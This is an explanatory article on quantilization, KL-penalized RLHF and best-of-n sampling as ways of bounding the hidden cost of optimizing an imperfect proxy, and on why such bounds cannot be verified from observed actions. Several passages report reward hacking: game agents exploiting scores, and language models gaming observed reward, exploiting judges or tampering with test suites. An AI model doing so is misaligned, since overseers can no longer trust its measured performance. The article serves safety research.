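# Quantilization's bounded-cost guarantee and its dependence on a trusted base distribution

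## Choosing actions by an imperfect score

Quantilization is a proposed way for an AI system to choose actions when the score guiding it omits some of what its designers care about. An ordinary optimizer takes the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions that people already have some reason to trust, such as what a human would do in the same position, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of it. Jessica Taylor set out the idea in a workshop paper and two forum posts in 2015 and 2016, when she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI.

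Quantilization is of interest mainly for its mathematical guarantee, which limits how much unforeseen harm to expect from the system. Developers of language models have adopted a different technique that penalizes drift away from a starting model. This technique is similar enough to quantilization to raise the question of whether it offers the same protection.

### What the score leaves out

The *proxy utility* is the score that designers give a system to optimize. It only partly captures the *true utility*, which is what the designers want from the system. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, the proxy is usually called the *proxy reward*.

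The standard example of a high score without the intended result comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a reinforcement learner that trained on the game's score and ended up travelling in a small fixed circle to hit a single boost, without completing the race. The learner had not malfunctioned. It maximized the score, and the designers had presumably assumed that a boat with a high score would also finish the race.

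Carey writes the true utility of an action as a sum of two parts: an explicit reward, which the system has, and an implicit reward, which it lacks. If the implicit part only ever subtracts, it is convenient to flip its sign and speak of a *hidden cost*, a non-negative harm of an action that the proxy utility leaves out. Then

true utility = proxy utility − hidden cost.

For the boat, the hidden cost of circling is whatever the designers lose when it doesn't finish the race. Carey also built an example where the hidden cost can be stated exactly. In the Atari game Video Pinball, a player can trap the ball between the upper-right bumpers indefinitely by nudging the table. To model a designer who wants a high score without that trick, Carey keeps the in-game score as the proxy and subtracts a fixed amount from the true utility for every time step the ball spends between the bumpers. The hidden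 cost is therefore proportional to how long the ball stays there, and a learner that has only the score has no incentive to release it.

Treating everything the proxy omits as a cost is an assumption, since a proxy can also undervalue good actions. Carey shows that quantilization then no longer offers the best guarantee. But costs are the worrying case, and outside games they can be large. MIRI's *New paper*, the November 2015 announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. The proxy may measure profit perfectly, but it omits the cost of a crash to everyone else.

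### Why searching harder makes the gap matter more

A proxy whose errors are small on average can still do large damage, depending on where the errors are. Suppose a proxy overstates the value of the actions people ordinarily take by 0.01 on average. It could be exactly right about nearly all of them and overstate about one in a million by 10,000. Someone who tries a few dozen actions and keeps the best will almost certainly never encounter such an action, but a system that can rank all of them will find one, because an action whose score greatly overstates its value has a good chance of ranking first. A stronger search selects more strongly for both true utility and error, and past some point the selection for error can outweigh the selection for utility.

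*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) established empirical formulas for this effect, relating true performance to how far the optimization has gone. Because human judgment is expensive to collect, the experimenters used a fixed "gold" reward model in its place and trained proxy reward models to imitate it. When they optimized a language model against a proxy, the gold score rose at first, then fell as the language model moved further from its starting point.

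Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to this design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, which learned from up to 300,000 comparisons between pairs of responses. They wanted to know how the useful amount of optimization depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. Their theoretical model is simple: the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the optimizer has to pick a good one using only the comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted departure from the starting model (in a unit defined below) and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the expected gain in true reward is at most

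σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second term in the braces comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, the data carry no information about any others, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the average by only about σ√(2 log N). The ceiling on what the data can support therefore rises very slowly; with p set to 1, going from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 raises it by less than 3%. Once K passes that ceiling, a policy can keep raising its proxy score, but the data cannot support any further gain in true reward. In the experiments, the square-root-logarithmic form fitted the measurements with an R² of 97% to 99%. The formula is an upper bound, so it explains why true reward stops rising, but it does not limit how far true reward may fall afterwards, which is what matters for safety.

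Recent language models show the same kind of gap in less artificial settings, though the evidence is patchier. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models, with no training on the specific tasks, achieved high observed reward while underperforming on safety objectives hidden from them, and that reinforcement learning did not correct this. Such behavior is commonly called *reward hacking*, though *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves the term for exploits that target the reward or the measuring mechanism itself, as opposed to looser failures of specification. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison that bears on whether more optimization leads to more reward hacking. On one benchmark, the exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant of the same model with reinforcement learning added. The difference is large but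 comes from one model family under one protocol. The survey treats it as suggestive and does not infer a general effect of scale from rates across different models. Another survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes how, as optimization pressure grows, models come to exploit the biases of whatever judges their output and eventually tamper with test suites or observation channels.

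### Two ways of staying near a base distribution

If the dangerous errors lie mostly among actions that hardly anyone takes, an obvious remedy is to keep the system close to actions that people do take. This requires a *base distribution*, a reference distribution over actions that the system samples from or that its designers keep it close to. It might give each action the probability that a human would take it, or it might be the output distribution of a pretrained language model, which has only learned to predict text. The probabilities matter because an action can be in the base distribution and still be extremely rare.

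In Taylor's proposal, the designers of a quantilizer choose a fraction q, say 0.01, rank the base distribution's actions by proxy utility, and have the system draw at random from the top 1%. At q = 1 the system imitates the base. As q shrinks toward zero, it approaches an ordinary maximizer but can still choose only actions the base could produce. MIRI describes the system between these extremes as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. Taylor proved that its expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the base's. GreaterWrong's reference page *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical buildable design.

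The other way is common engineering practice. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers start from a pretrained language model, collect human judgments about which of two responses is better, and fit a reward model to those judgments. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The rule by which a system assigns probabilities to its actions in each situation is its *policy*, and here the starting model's policy serves as the base. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the objective as finding the policy π that maximizes

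E[U(π)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where U is the proxy reward, π₀ the base policy, KL the divergence between them and β a coefficient that sets how much departure costs. The main purpose of the penalty, on their account, is to limit the consequences of errors in the reward model by keeping the policy in the region where that model learned. Some developers adjust β during training so that the divergence stays near a target, which turns the penalty into something like a budget.

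How much of this is still current depends on the kind of training. Aouad and colleagues call a fixed divergence budget the consensus recipe against over-optimization. But Lambert says in a 2026 lecture on post-training, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, that the penalty for diverging from a reference model is disappearing from recipes for agents that use tools. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no reference policy. Lambert's explanation is that rewards a program can verify, such as those for a correct answer, are much less prone to over-optimization than learned reward models.

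### Probability ratios and KL divergence

The simplest measure of how close a policy is to its base is the *probability ratio* of a single action, which is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base. A ratio of 1 means the probability hasn't changed, and a ratio of 5 means the action has become five times as likely.

*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) combines the ratios of all actions into one number. It is the average, over the new policy's own actions, of the logarithm of the probability ratio:

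KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) · log[π(a) / π₀(a)].

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. Suppose an assistant can respond to a user's draft only by criticizing it or flattering the user. The base policy criticizes nine times in ten. Training on a proxy that rewards pleasing users shifts the policy to criticizing half the time and flattering half the time.

| Action | Base probability | New probability | Ratio | Log of ratio | New probability × log |
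|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticize | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.56 | −0.59 | −0.29 |
| Flatter | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.61 | 0.80 |

The last column adds up to a KL divergence of 0.51 nats. This is low even though flattery has become five times as likely, because the average also includes the action that became less likely, and the logarithm compresses the large ratio.

The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Weighting by the base's probabilities instead gives 0.37 nats for the same pair of policies. RLHF uses the version in the table, which penalizes a policy for putting probability where the base puts little. If the policy gives any probability to an action that the base never takes, the divergence is infinite. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, notes that at a divergence of zero the two distributions produce identical outputs.

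No one can sum over every text a language model could write, so developers estimate the KL divergence. They let the new model write something, compute the log-probability of that text under both models, and subtract. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, suggest a helpful way to interpret the result. If an observer watches the new policy's actions without knowing which of the two policies produced them, the KL divergence is the amount of evidence the observer should expect to collect that it was the new one.

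### Heavy and light tails

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, that probability multiplied by e^(tx) goes to infinity for every positive t. Otherwise the distribution is *light-tailed*, as the normal distribution is. For example, suppose a heavy-tailed quantity exceeds x with probability 1/x² and a light-tailed one does so with probability e^(−x). At x = 10, the probabilities are 1 in 100 and about 1 in 22,000. At x = 100, they are 1 in 10,000 and about 4 in 10^44. As an intuition, Kwa and colleagues suggest that if two independent heavy-tailed draws have a large sum, the most likely explanation is that one draw was enormous, not that both were fairly large. The error in a proxy reward also has a tail, and if that tail is heavy, a few responses may score far above their worth.

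### A one-in-a-billion catastrophe

Suppose a base distribution picks a catastrophic action with probability one in a billion. That action has a hidden cost of 1,000,000 units of utility, and every other action has a hidden cost of zero. The expected hidden cost of acting from the base is then 1,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 0.001. Many trusted people could likewise cause a catastrophe but practically never do, such as an engineer who could open a dam's gates at the wrong moment. The proxy utility omits the hidden cost, so it gives no protection if the catastrophic action scores well.

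Staying near the base distribution should keep very bad outcomes rare if they are rare under the base. Cohen and colleagues explain that a KL penalty appears to do this because it is large when a policy gives substantial probability to something the base almost never does. They describe quantilization as a "closely related approach". If they are right, developers who train with the penalty already have most of what Taylor wanted from quantilization, in a form that works on large models. But Cohen and colleagues also argue that the penalty becomes unreliable when the base is only a learned imitation of the people its designers trust, and Kwa and colleagues argue that heavy-tailed reward errors can make it fail even at a very small divergence. Quantilization limits the ratio of policy probability to base probability for each action separately, while the KL penalty depends on the average logarithm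 of that ratio. The dispute is over whether the penalty still gives roughly what quantilization guarantees.

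## The case for quantilization: a cap on how much likelier any action can become

Take an assistant whose task is to cut an office's electricity bill. Its proxy utility is the money saved, and its base distribution gives each action the probability that a competent facilities manager would choose it. A q-quantilizer for this task goes down the list of actions from the highest proxy utility, adding up base probabilities until the total reaches q. It keeps that part of the distribution and discards the rest. It then divides what it kept by q, so that the probabilities again add up to 1, and draws an action at random. With q = 0.2, the result is:

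| Action | Proxy utility | Base probability | Part kept | Quantilizer's probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut off the ventilation | 90 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Replace the lamps | 60 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 5 |
| Turn down the heating at night | 40 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.375 | 1.25 |
| Switch supplier | 40 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| Put up reminder notices | 10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
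| Commission another audit | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ventilation and the lamps have a combined base probability of 0.10, which leaves room for another 0.10. The heating and the supplier tie at 40 and have a combined base probability of 0.40, so only a quarter of that fits. Taylor's definition keeps a quarter of each. Carey allows tied actions to be placed in any order. Putting the supplier first would give it all the remaining room and raise its probability to 0.5, five times its base probability. The expected proxy utility is the same either way.

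The "top 20%" means 20% of the base's probability, not 20% of the listed options. Listing a thousand trivial variants of shutting off the ventilation therefore doesn't make a shutoff more likely, because the variants share the 0.01 probability that the manager gives to shutting it off.

### The bound

No action in the table became more than five times as likely as it was under the base, and five is 1/q. A limit of this kind is a *probability-ratio cap*. To see that it always holds, write π₀(a) for an action's base probability and π(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Above the cutoff, the quantilizer keeps all of π₀(a) and divides by q, so π(a) equals π₀(a)/q. Below the cutoff, π(a) is zero. At the cutoff it keeps only part of π₀(a) before dividing. So for every action

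π(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of each action. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ π(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(a)·c(a),

which means that the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the base's.

The proof assumes nothing about c except that it is never negative. The same quantilizer therefore satisfies the inequality for every non-negative cost function, and designers don't have to know which actions are harmful or by how much. The proof doesn't depend on the proxy utility either, so the bound would hold even if the proxy ranked the most harmful actions highest.

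Suppose that shutting off the ventilation has a hidden cost of 200, because people fall ill, and that the other actions have none. The manager's expected hidden cost is then 2 and the quantilizer's is 10, which is five times as much and the most the guarantee allows. The quantilizer's expected proxy utility is 51.5 and the manager's is 25.3, so after subtracting the hidden cost, the quantilizer still has the higher expected true utility, 41.5 compared with 23.3. A maximizer shuts off the ventilation every time and gets 90 − 200 = −110. If the hidden cost had been unrelated to the score, the quantilizer's expected cost would have been no higher than the manager's. The factor of 1/q covers the worst case, in which all of the hidden cost lies in the best-scoring fraction.

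In the one-in-a-billion example, the base's expected hidden cost was 0.001. A 0.01-quantilizer chooses the catastrophe with probability at most one in ten million, and its expected hidden cost is at most 0.1. It reaches these limits if the catastrophe scores in the top 1%, and otherwise it never chooses the catastrophe. Both limits rise in proportion as q falls, and when q is one in a billion, the cap allows the quantilizer to choose the catastrophe with certainty. The guarantee also depends on the base's own expected cost being low, and it covers only a single choice. MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

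MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of *satisficing*, which means settling for an action that is good enough instead of seeking the best. Plain satisficing sets a minimum score but leaves open which of the acceptable actions the system takes. One effective way to pass almost any minimum is to build a maximizer, and a satisficer's goal gives it no reason not to do this. Quantilization's cap applies to building a maximizer as it does to any other action. If the people the base distribution is modeled on would build one one time in a billion, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most one time in ten million. The cap also limits the risk in MIRI's example of a system that lowers cancer rates by making some other terminal illness more common. Hardly any medical researcher would carry out that plan, so a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it even though it may score very well.

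### Why the guarantee requires the cap

Suppose that some other kind of system has the same guarantee, so that its expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the base's for every non-negative cost function. Pick any action a\* and consider the cost function that equals 1 at a\* and 0 everywhere else. Under this function the base's expected cost is just π₀(a\*), and the system's is π(a\*). The guarantee then requires

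π(a\*) ≤ π₀(a\*)/q.

The same argument applies to every action, so the cap must hold for all of them. If a system exceeds the cap on even one action, the guarantee fails, because that action may be the one with the hidden cost.

If the base distribution gives an action zero probability, a system with the guarantee can't take that action either. Carey proves that any strategy giving such an action positive probability has no lower limit on its performance, because the action's hidden cost could be arbitrarily large without raising the base's expected cost.

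The converse also explains why a quantilizer chooses at random. A system that always takes the same action gives it a probability of 1, so its ratio is 1/π₀(a). If the base spreads its probability evenly over a million actions, that ratio is a million, while a random draw from the top 1% has a ratio of 100. Carey points out that this is a problem for a family of methods that mix imitation with optimization. A system that picks the action with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to the demonstrations still picks a single action, so the loss it risks has no limit as the number of possible actions approaches a continuum.

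A fair objection is that this reasoning treats the hidden cost as if an adversary had chosen it after seeing the policy. In ordinary circumstances, always taking the action at the 99th percentile looks reasonably safe. If designers knew how the proxy's errors were distributed, they could calculate the best percentile and always take that action, although the calculation can be very sensitive to small mistakes about the distribution. But quantilization is meant for designers whose only knowledge of the hidden cost is its average under the base distribution, so they can't easily dismiss the worst case.

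### Why the quantilizer fills the top fraction first

Many policies obey a given cap, including the base distribution itself, and the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy utility among them. The cap limits the probability of each action a to π₀(a)/q. These limits sum to 1/q, so when q is below 1, a policy cannot give every action its maximum probability. If an action is below its limit while a lower-scoring action has some probability, moving a little of that probability to the higher-scoring action raises the expected proxy utility without breaking any cap. The only policy that cannot be improved this way gives the highest-scoring action its maximum probability, then the next highest, and so on until the total reaches 1. Apart from the handling of ties, this policy is the q-quantilizer.

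An obvious alternative is to imitate the manager most of the time and maximize occasionally. Maximizing about 4% of the time raises the probability of shutting off the ventilation to 0.05, so the highest ratio is 5, the same as for the 0.2-quantilizer. But the expected proxy utility is only 27.9, compared with 51.5 for the quantilizer, because the mixture makes only the top-scoring action more likely. It chooses the lamps slightly less often than the manager does.

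### A worst-case bound on true utility

Taylor gave a second reading of the quantilizer that starts from the proxy's accuracy. Suppose designers know that the proxy differs from the true utility by at most k on average over the base's actions, but not where the differences lie. They want the policy whose true utility is highest in the worst case that fits this knowledge.

Errors that make the proxy too low can only be good news, so in the worst case every error is an overestimate. That amounts to a hidden cost with an expected value of k under the base. An enemy placing this cost to do the most damage would put all of it on the action with the highest probability ratio, and the expected loss would be k times that ratio. A policy's guaranteed true utility is therefore

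expected proxy utility − k · (highest probability ratio).

Among policies whose highest ratio is at most 1/q, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy utility. The best guarantee therefore always belongs to some quantilizer, and what remains is to find the right q. For the office example with k = 2:

| q | Expected proxy utility | Worst-case hidden cost (k/q) | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
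| 1 (imitation) | 25.3 | 2 | 23.3 |
| 0.5 | 44.6 | 4 | 40.6 |
| 0.2 | 51.5 | 10 | 41.5 |
| 0.1 | 63 | 20 | 43 |
| 0.05 | 66 | 40 | 26 |
| 0.01 | 90 | 200 | −110 |

The best choice is q = 0.1, at which the assistant either replaces the lamps or shuts off the ventilation. The general rule is to keep admitting actions as long as their proxy utility exceeds the value guaranteed so far. The lamps, at 60, are worth admitting, but the heating and the supplier, at 40, would lower the guarantee below 43.

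Designers should be more cautious when the proxy is less accurate. At k = 5, the best q rises to 0.5, with a guarantee of 34.6. At k = 30, no quantilizer guarantees a positive result, so if zero is the value of leaving the office alone, the designers should not run the system. If k is positive and the proxy utility has a maximum, they should never push q toward zero, because k/q grows without limit and the expected proxy utility does not.

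Everything here rests on k, which the designers have to supply. The proxy itself contains no information about how wrong it is.

### Best-of-n sampling has a cap of n

A quantilizer needs the score that separates the top fraction from the rest, but nobody can rank every text a language model might write to find it. *Best-of-n* sampling avoids the problem by drawing n samples from the base and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, count it among the most widely used methods for improving a model's responses without retraining it.

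For best-of-n to output an action, at least one of the n draws must have produced that action. Each draw does so with probability π₀(a). The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, a fact known as the *union bound*. So

π(a) ≤ n · π₀(a),

and the expected hidden cost is at most n times the base's, by the same multiplication as before. Best-of-100 thus has the guarantee of a 0.01-quantilizer. In the running example its chance of choosing the catastrophe is at most one in ten million.

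This argument doesn't depend on the scores, so the same cap holds for any rule that picks one of n independent draws, even a rule designed to do harm. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the cap by symmetry for a checker that only marks responses as acceptable or not. The n draws are interchangeable, so a response's ratio equals n times the chance that a given draw is picked if it is that response, and this chance can't exceed 1. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses the cap much as Taylor did, to show that a reward model's error in predicting which of two responses would win a comparison is at most n times as large under best-of-n as under the base distribution.

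An exact formula shows where in the ranking the ratio comes close to n. Let F(a) be the chance that a base draw scores no higher than a, and F⁻(a) the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two actions tie, then according to Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, best-of-n outputs a with probability

F(a)ⁿ − F⁻(a)ⁿ.

This holds because the winner scores no higher than a exactly when all n draws do. The difference between F(a) and F⁻(a) is π₀(a), so the expression factors into π₀(a) times a sum of n terms, each a product of n − 1 probabilities and therefore at most 1. *BOND* (2024), which presents a way to train a model to reproduce best-of-n's output directly, derives such a sum by splitting the cases according to which of the n draws was the first copy of the winner. The ratio depends only on an action's rank, so it can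 be estimated from samples alone. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, use this to evaluate models whose providers don't reveal response probabilities.

When each action is improbable, the ratio is close to n·F(a)ⁿ⁻¹. For best-of-100, that is about 100 at the top of the ranking, 37 at the 99th percentile and 0.6 at the 95th. A 0.01-quantilizer has a ratio of 100 throughout its top 1% and zero below. The ratio for best-of-100 declines gradually instead, which slightly lowers performance. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n beats a fresh draw from the base at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 99.0% for n = 100. The 0.01-quantilizer would do so 99.5% of the time. In the office example, best-of-5 has an expected proxy utility of 48.7, compared with 51.5 for the 0.2-quantilizer, and an expected hidden cost of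 9.8, compared with 10.

The cap of n is sometimes far above the largest ratio possible. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with two equally likely outputs. The better output's probability can rise only from 0.5 to 1, a ratio of 2, however large n is. This seldom happens when language models write long responses, because almost every particular response is improbable.

A cap that grows with n still allows considerable damage, some of which has appeared in experiments. Schweisthal and colleagues stored 512 responses to each of 1,319 test problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, for three small language models. As n rose, a reward model's average score for the selected response kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern on GSM8K with the same family of reward model. These results are compatible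 with the bound, which limits how fast things can get worse but does not guarantee improvement.

Huang and colleagues also worked out how fast the damage can grow when designers know the reward model's mean squared error under the base, and not just its average error. If the mean squared error is ε², best-of-n can lose up to about √n · ε in true reward by overfitting to the errors, and they construct cases where it loses about that much. This limit grows more slowly than n because squaring gives large errors more weight. A reward model that is wildly wrong about a few rare responses has a high mean squared error, so a low mean squared error rules out the most damaging distributions of error.

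With this kind of knowledge, the best policy also has a different shape. Huang and colleagues' alternative gives each response a ratio that is zero below a reward threshold and rises linearly with reward above it. The ratio is still capped, at roughly the range of possible rewards divided by a coefficient that the designer sets. A quantilizer with the same cap would have at least as high an expected proxy reward. But the alternative matches the best achievable dependence on mean squared error, up to a constant, and best-of-n in general does not. So the claim that quantilizers are optimal depends on the designers knowing little.

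Choosing n poses the same problem as choosing q. Schweisthal and colleagues estimate the improvement over the base for each candidate n and select the one whose lower confidence limit is highest. If no limit is positive, they use n = 1, which is plain sampling from the base. In their test of a strong model with a weak reward model, this led to fewer harmful choices than picking the n with the highest estimated value. Always using n = 256 did poorly. However, the method needs a record of true rewards for some of the base's responses, and it loses precision at large n.

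### When the proxy also leaves out benefits

So far we have assumed that the proxy omits only costs. Carey drops this assumption by defining a *robust reward problem*, in which the explicit reward U is known but the implicit reward I is not, and I may be positive or negative. The demonstrations that make up the base are assumed to be adequate to within k, meaning that their average implicit reward is at least −k. The goal is to maximize true utility in the worst case over every I consistent with the assumptions. The best strategy depends on which limits the designers can place on I.

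| Limit on the omitted part | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | Quantilizing | quantilizer's expected U − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −c | Optimizing or imitating, whichever guarantees more | highest U − c, or the base's expected U − k |
| None | Imitating | base's expected U − k |

If the implicit reward is never above c, then c minus the implicit reward is never negative and can be treated as a cost. The average of this cost under the base distribution is at most c + k. Quantilizing multiplies that average by at most 1/q, and rearranging gives the formula in the table. Taylor's result is the case where c = 0.

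Quantilizing remains optimal here, but the guarantee can become very weak. In the running example, with k = 0.001 and q = 0.01, the worst-case loss from the omitted part is 0.1. If that part could also be worth as much as +1 for some actions, the worst-case loss rises to 99.1. The base might do a lot of unrecorded harm that its unrecorded benefits almost exactly offset, and the quantilizer could multiply the harm by a hundred and lose the benefits. Designers would respond by raising q. In the office example with k = 2, allowing omitted benefits of up to 10 raises the best q from 0.1 to 0.5 and lowers the guarantee from 43 to 30.6.

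If the omitted part can lower an action's value by at most c but can raise it without limit, quantilizing is no longer the best choice. An optimizer then loses at most c, and an imitator loses at most k on average. Carey shows that every strategy is a mixture of imitating the base and doing something else that completely avoids at least one of the base's actions. An adversary can make every action in the second component lose the full c, and still keep the base's average loss within k by making the avoided action very good. The mixture's guarantee is therefore at most a weighted average of the guarantees for imitating and optimizing, so it can't exceed the larger of them. The printed theorem claims that it can't exceed either, but the proof doesn't support this, and imitation itself would violate it whenever it has the larger guarantee. In the office example with k = 2 and c = 200, imitating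 guarantees 23.3, optimizing −110, and the 0.1-quantilizer −137. With c = 30, optimizing guarantees 60 and is the best choice.

If nothing limits the enemy, it can make any strategy except exact imitation of the base perform arbitrarily badly in expectation. A strategy that differs even slightly from the base must take some action more often than the base does and another less often. The enemy can attach a large harm to the first action and a benefit to the second, sized to cancel exactly under the base. The strategy then gets more of the harm and less of the benefit, and the enemy can worsen its expected performance without limit by scaling both up.

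These results weaken the case for quantilization less than they seem to, because Carey's k is a net average under the base distribution, in which benefits the proxy omits offset harms it omits. Taylor's second reading instead uses the proxy's average absolute error. If designers know that the omitted harms alone average at most k under the base distribution, the quantilizer's expected true utility is still at least its expected proxy utility minus k/q in all three of Carey's cases. Any benefits the proxy omits can only add to true utility.

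To rely on the bound, someone must know that the harms alone are small. That is plausible for contained tasks such as replacing a building's lamps, where the effects mostly stay in the building and a manager's routine choices do little unrecorded harm. It is much less plausible for a system acting freely in the world. An ordinary phone call may delay someone by a minute and so, through a chain of accidents, cause or prevent a car crash. The two possibilities roughly cancel for a person who can't foresee either, but the harms alone may add up to a great deal. MIRI reports that Taylor's paper identifies this weakness, showing that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. In Carey's experiments, however, quantilizers did best on a task for which the theory gives them no guarantee. Still, the bound gives the most reason to trust a system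 in advance when the job is narrow and people already do it without much unrecorded harm.

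## Why observed actions cannot show that the bound holds

Suppose the office assistant shuts off the ventilation on its first day. The facilities manager would have done so one time in a hundred, the 0.2-quantilizer one time in twenty, and a maximizer every time. An observer cannot tell from the action alone which of the three chose it.

The guarantee is that the system's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the base's. Both quantities are fixed before the system draws an action, so the action drawn doesn't affect whether the bound holds. If the assistant replaces the lamps and nobody is hurt, the bound isn't confirmed, because systems that violate it can also replace lamps. Nor is it refuted if the assistant shuts off the ventilation and people fall ill, because the base gives that action a positive probability and the bound allows the system to take it with up to five times that probability.

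Data privacy has a guarantee of the same form. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a PhD thesis, argues that any criterion for whether a database is anonymized will be flawed, and that anonymization should be a property of the process that produced the database. A randomized process is *differentially private* if changing one person's record never makes any output more than e^ε times as likely, where ε is a small number the designers choose. This caps a probability ratio as quantilization does, with e^ε in place of 1/q, so results about whether outsiders can check differential privacy are also relevant to quantilizers.

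### The evidence in a single action

By Bayes' rule, an observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under them. If the hypotheses are that the quantilizer chose action a and that the base distribution did, this ratio is π(a)/π₀(a), which the cap limits to 1/q. Someone who thought the 0.2-quantilizer and the manager equally likely to be in charge should favor the quantilizer five to one after seeing new lamps, but only 1.25 to one after seeing the heating turned down. With q = 0.01, a single action can shift the odds toward the quantilizer by at most a factor of 100.

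A single action can, however, prove that a system is not the 0.2-quantilizer. The 0.2-quantilizer never puts up reminder notices, so a system that puts one up must be something else. But the notice is no evidence against the bound, because the manager also puts up notices and the manager's own distribution satisfies the bound trivially. The guarantee depends only on obeying the cap, which a system can do without being a quantilizer.

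A catastrophe is stronger evidence than a notice, but it still doesn't prove that the bound failed. In the one-in-a-billion example, a 0.01-quantilizer chooses the catastrophic action with probability at most one in ten million, while a maximizer that ranks it first chooses it with certainty. Observing the catastrophe therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the maximizer by at least ten million. An investigator who had given the maximizer one chance in a thousand should now favor it by about ten thousand to one. However, this calculation assumes that the base probability is known. If the trusted people would have taken the action one time in a thousand, a 0.01-quantilizer could take it one time in ten without exceeding its cap. The investigator can't tell from the event alone whether the sampler exceeded its cap or the trusted people were more likely to take the action than anyone believed.

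### What a long record can refute

A few actions are enough to distinguish a quantilizer from its base distribution. Three independent actions that all fall in the top 1% are a million times as likely under a 0.01-quantilizer as under the base. But this evidence does little to establish the cap, because many other systems also act from the top 1% while making some action more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base.

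Suppose a system behaves as a proper 0.01-quantilizer, except that one time in a million it takes the catastrophic action. Suppose also that this action scores outside the top 1%, so a proper quantilizer would never take it. The system takes the action with 1,000 times its base probability, which is ten times the cap, and the expected hidden cost is 1 when the limit is 0.1. Over a thousand decisions, there is a 99.9% chance that the system takes only actions a proper quantilizer could have taken.

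A record can refute the cap in two ways. First, the system may take an action that the base never takes, which makes the ratio infinite, so no value of q allows it. This test rarely helps with language models, which give almost every possible text some tiny probability. Second, an action may occur far too often. The 0.2-quantilizer may shut off the ventilation at most 5% of the time, so if an assistant does so in 20 of 100 independent decisions, either the cap is broken or something with a probability of about one in ten million has happened. To draw this conclusion, the auditor has to know that the manager's own rate is 1%.

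No record can prove the cap in the same way. In *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, Gilbert and McMillan (2018) proved that someone who can only submit inputs and observe random outputs, with no further information, cannot verify the strict form of a privacy guarantee with any finite number of queries. Verification becomes possible if the owner supplies a description of the output probabilities, even an untrusted one. The number of queries needed then grows at least in proportion to 1/β, where β is the smallest probability in the description. If β is one in a billion, verification takes a billion queries or more.

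The reason for the impossibility also applies directly to quantilizers. Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* that the outputs with the largest ratio may be very unlikely to appear in a sample, and an observer who doesn't know the probabilities can't tell when the sample is large enough to include them. Estimation is possible if the probabilities vary smoothly from one output to the next, but a provider can also lie about this smoothness. An estimate that contradicts the provider's claims therefore shows that the provider lied, but one that agrees with them may only show that the provider tricked the estimator.

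### Clean records and the rule of three

Absence of harm is evidence, and its strength can be calculated. If a catastrophe has probability p on each independent draw, the chance that n draws contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n draws without a catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n (the *rule of three*). If p were higher, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in n draws would be less than 5%.

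In the running example, where the catastrophe costs 1,000,000, the rule gives:

| Clean draws | 95% upper limit on probability | Expected hidden cost at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.001 |

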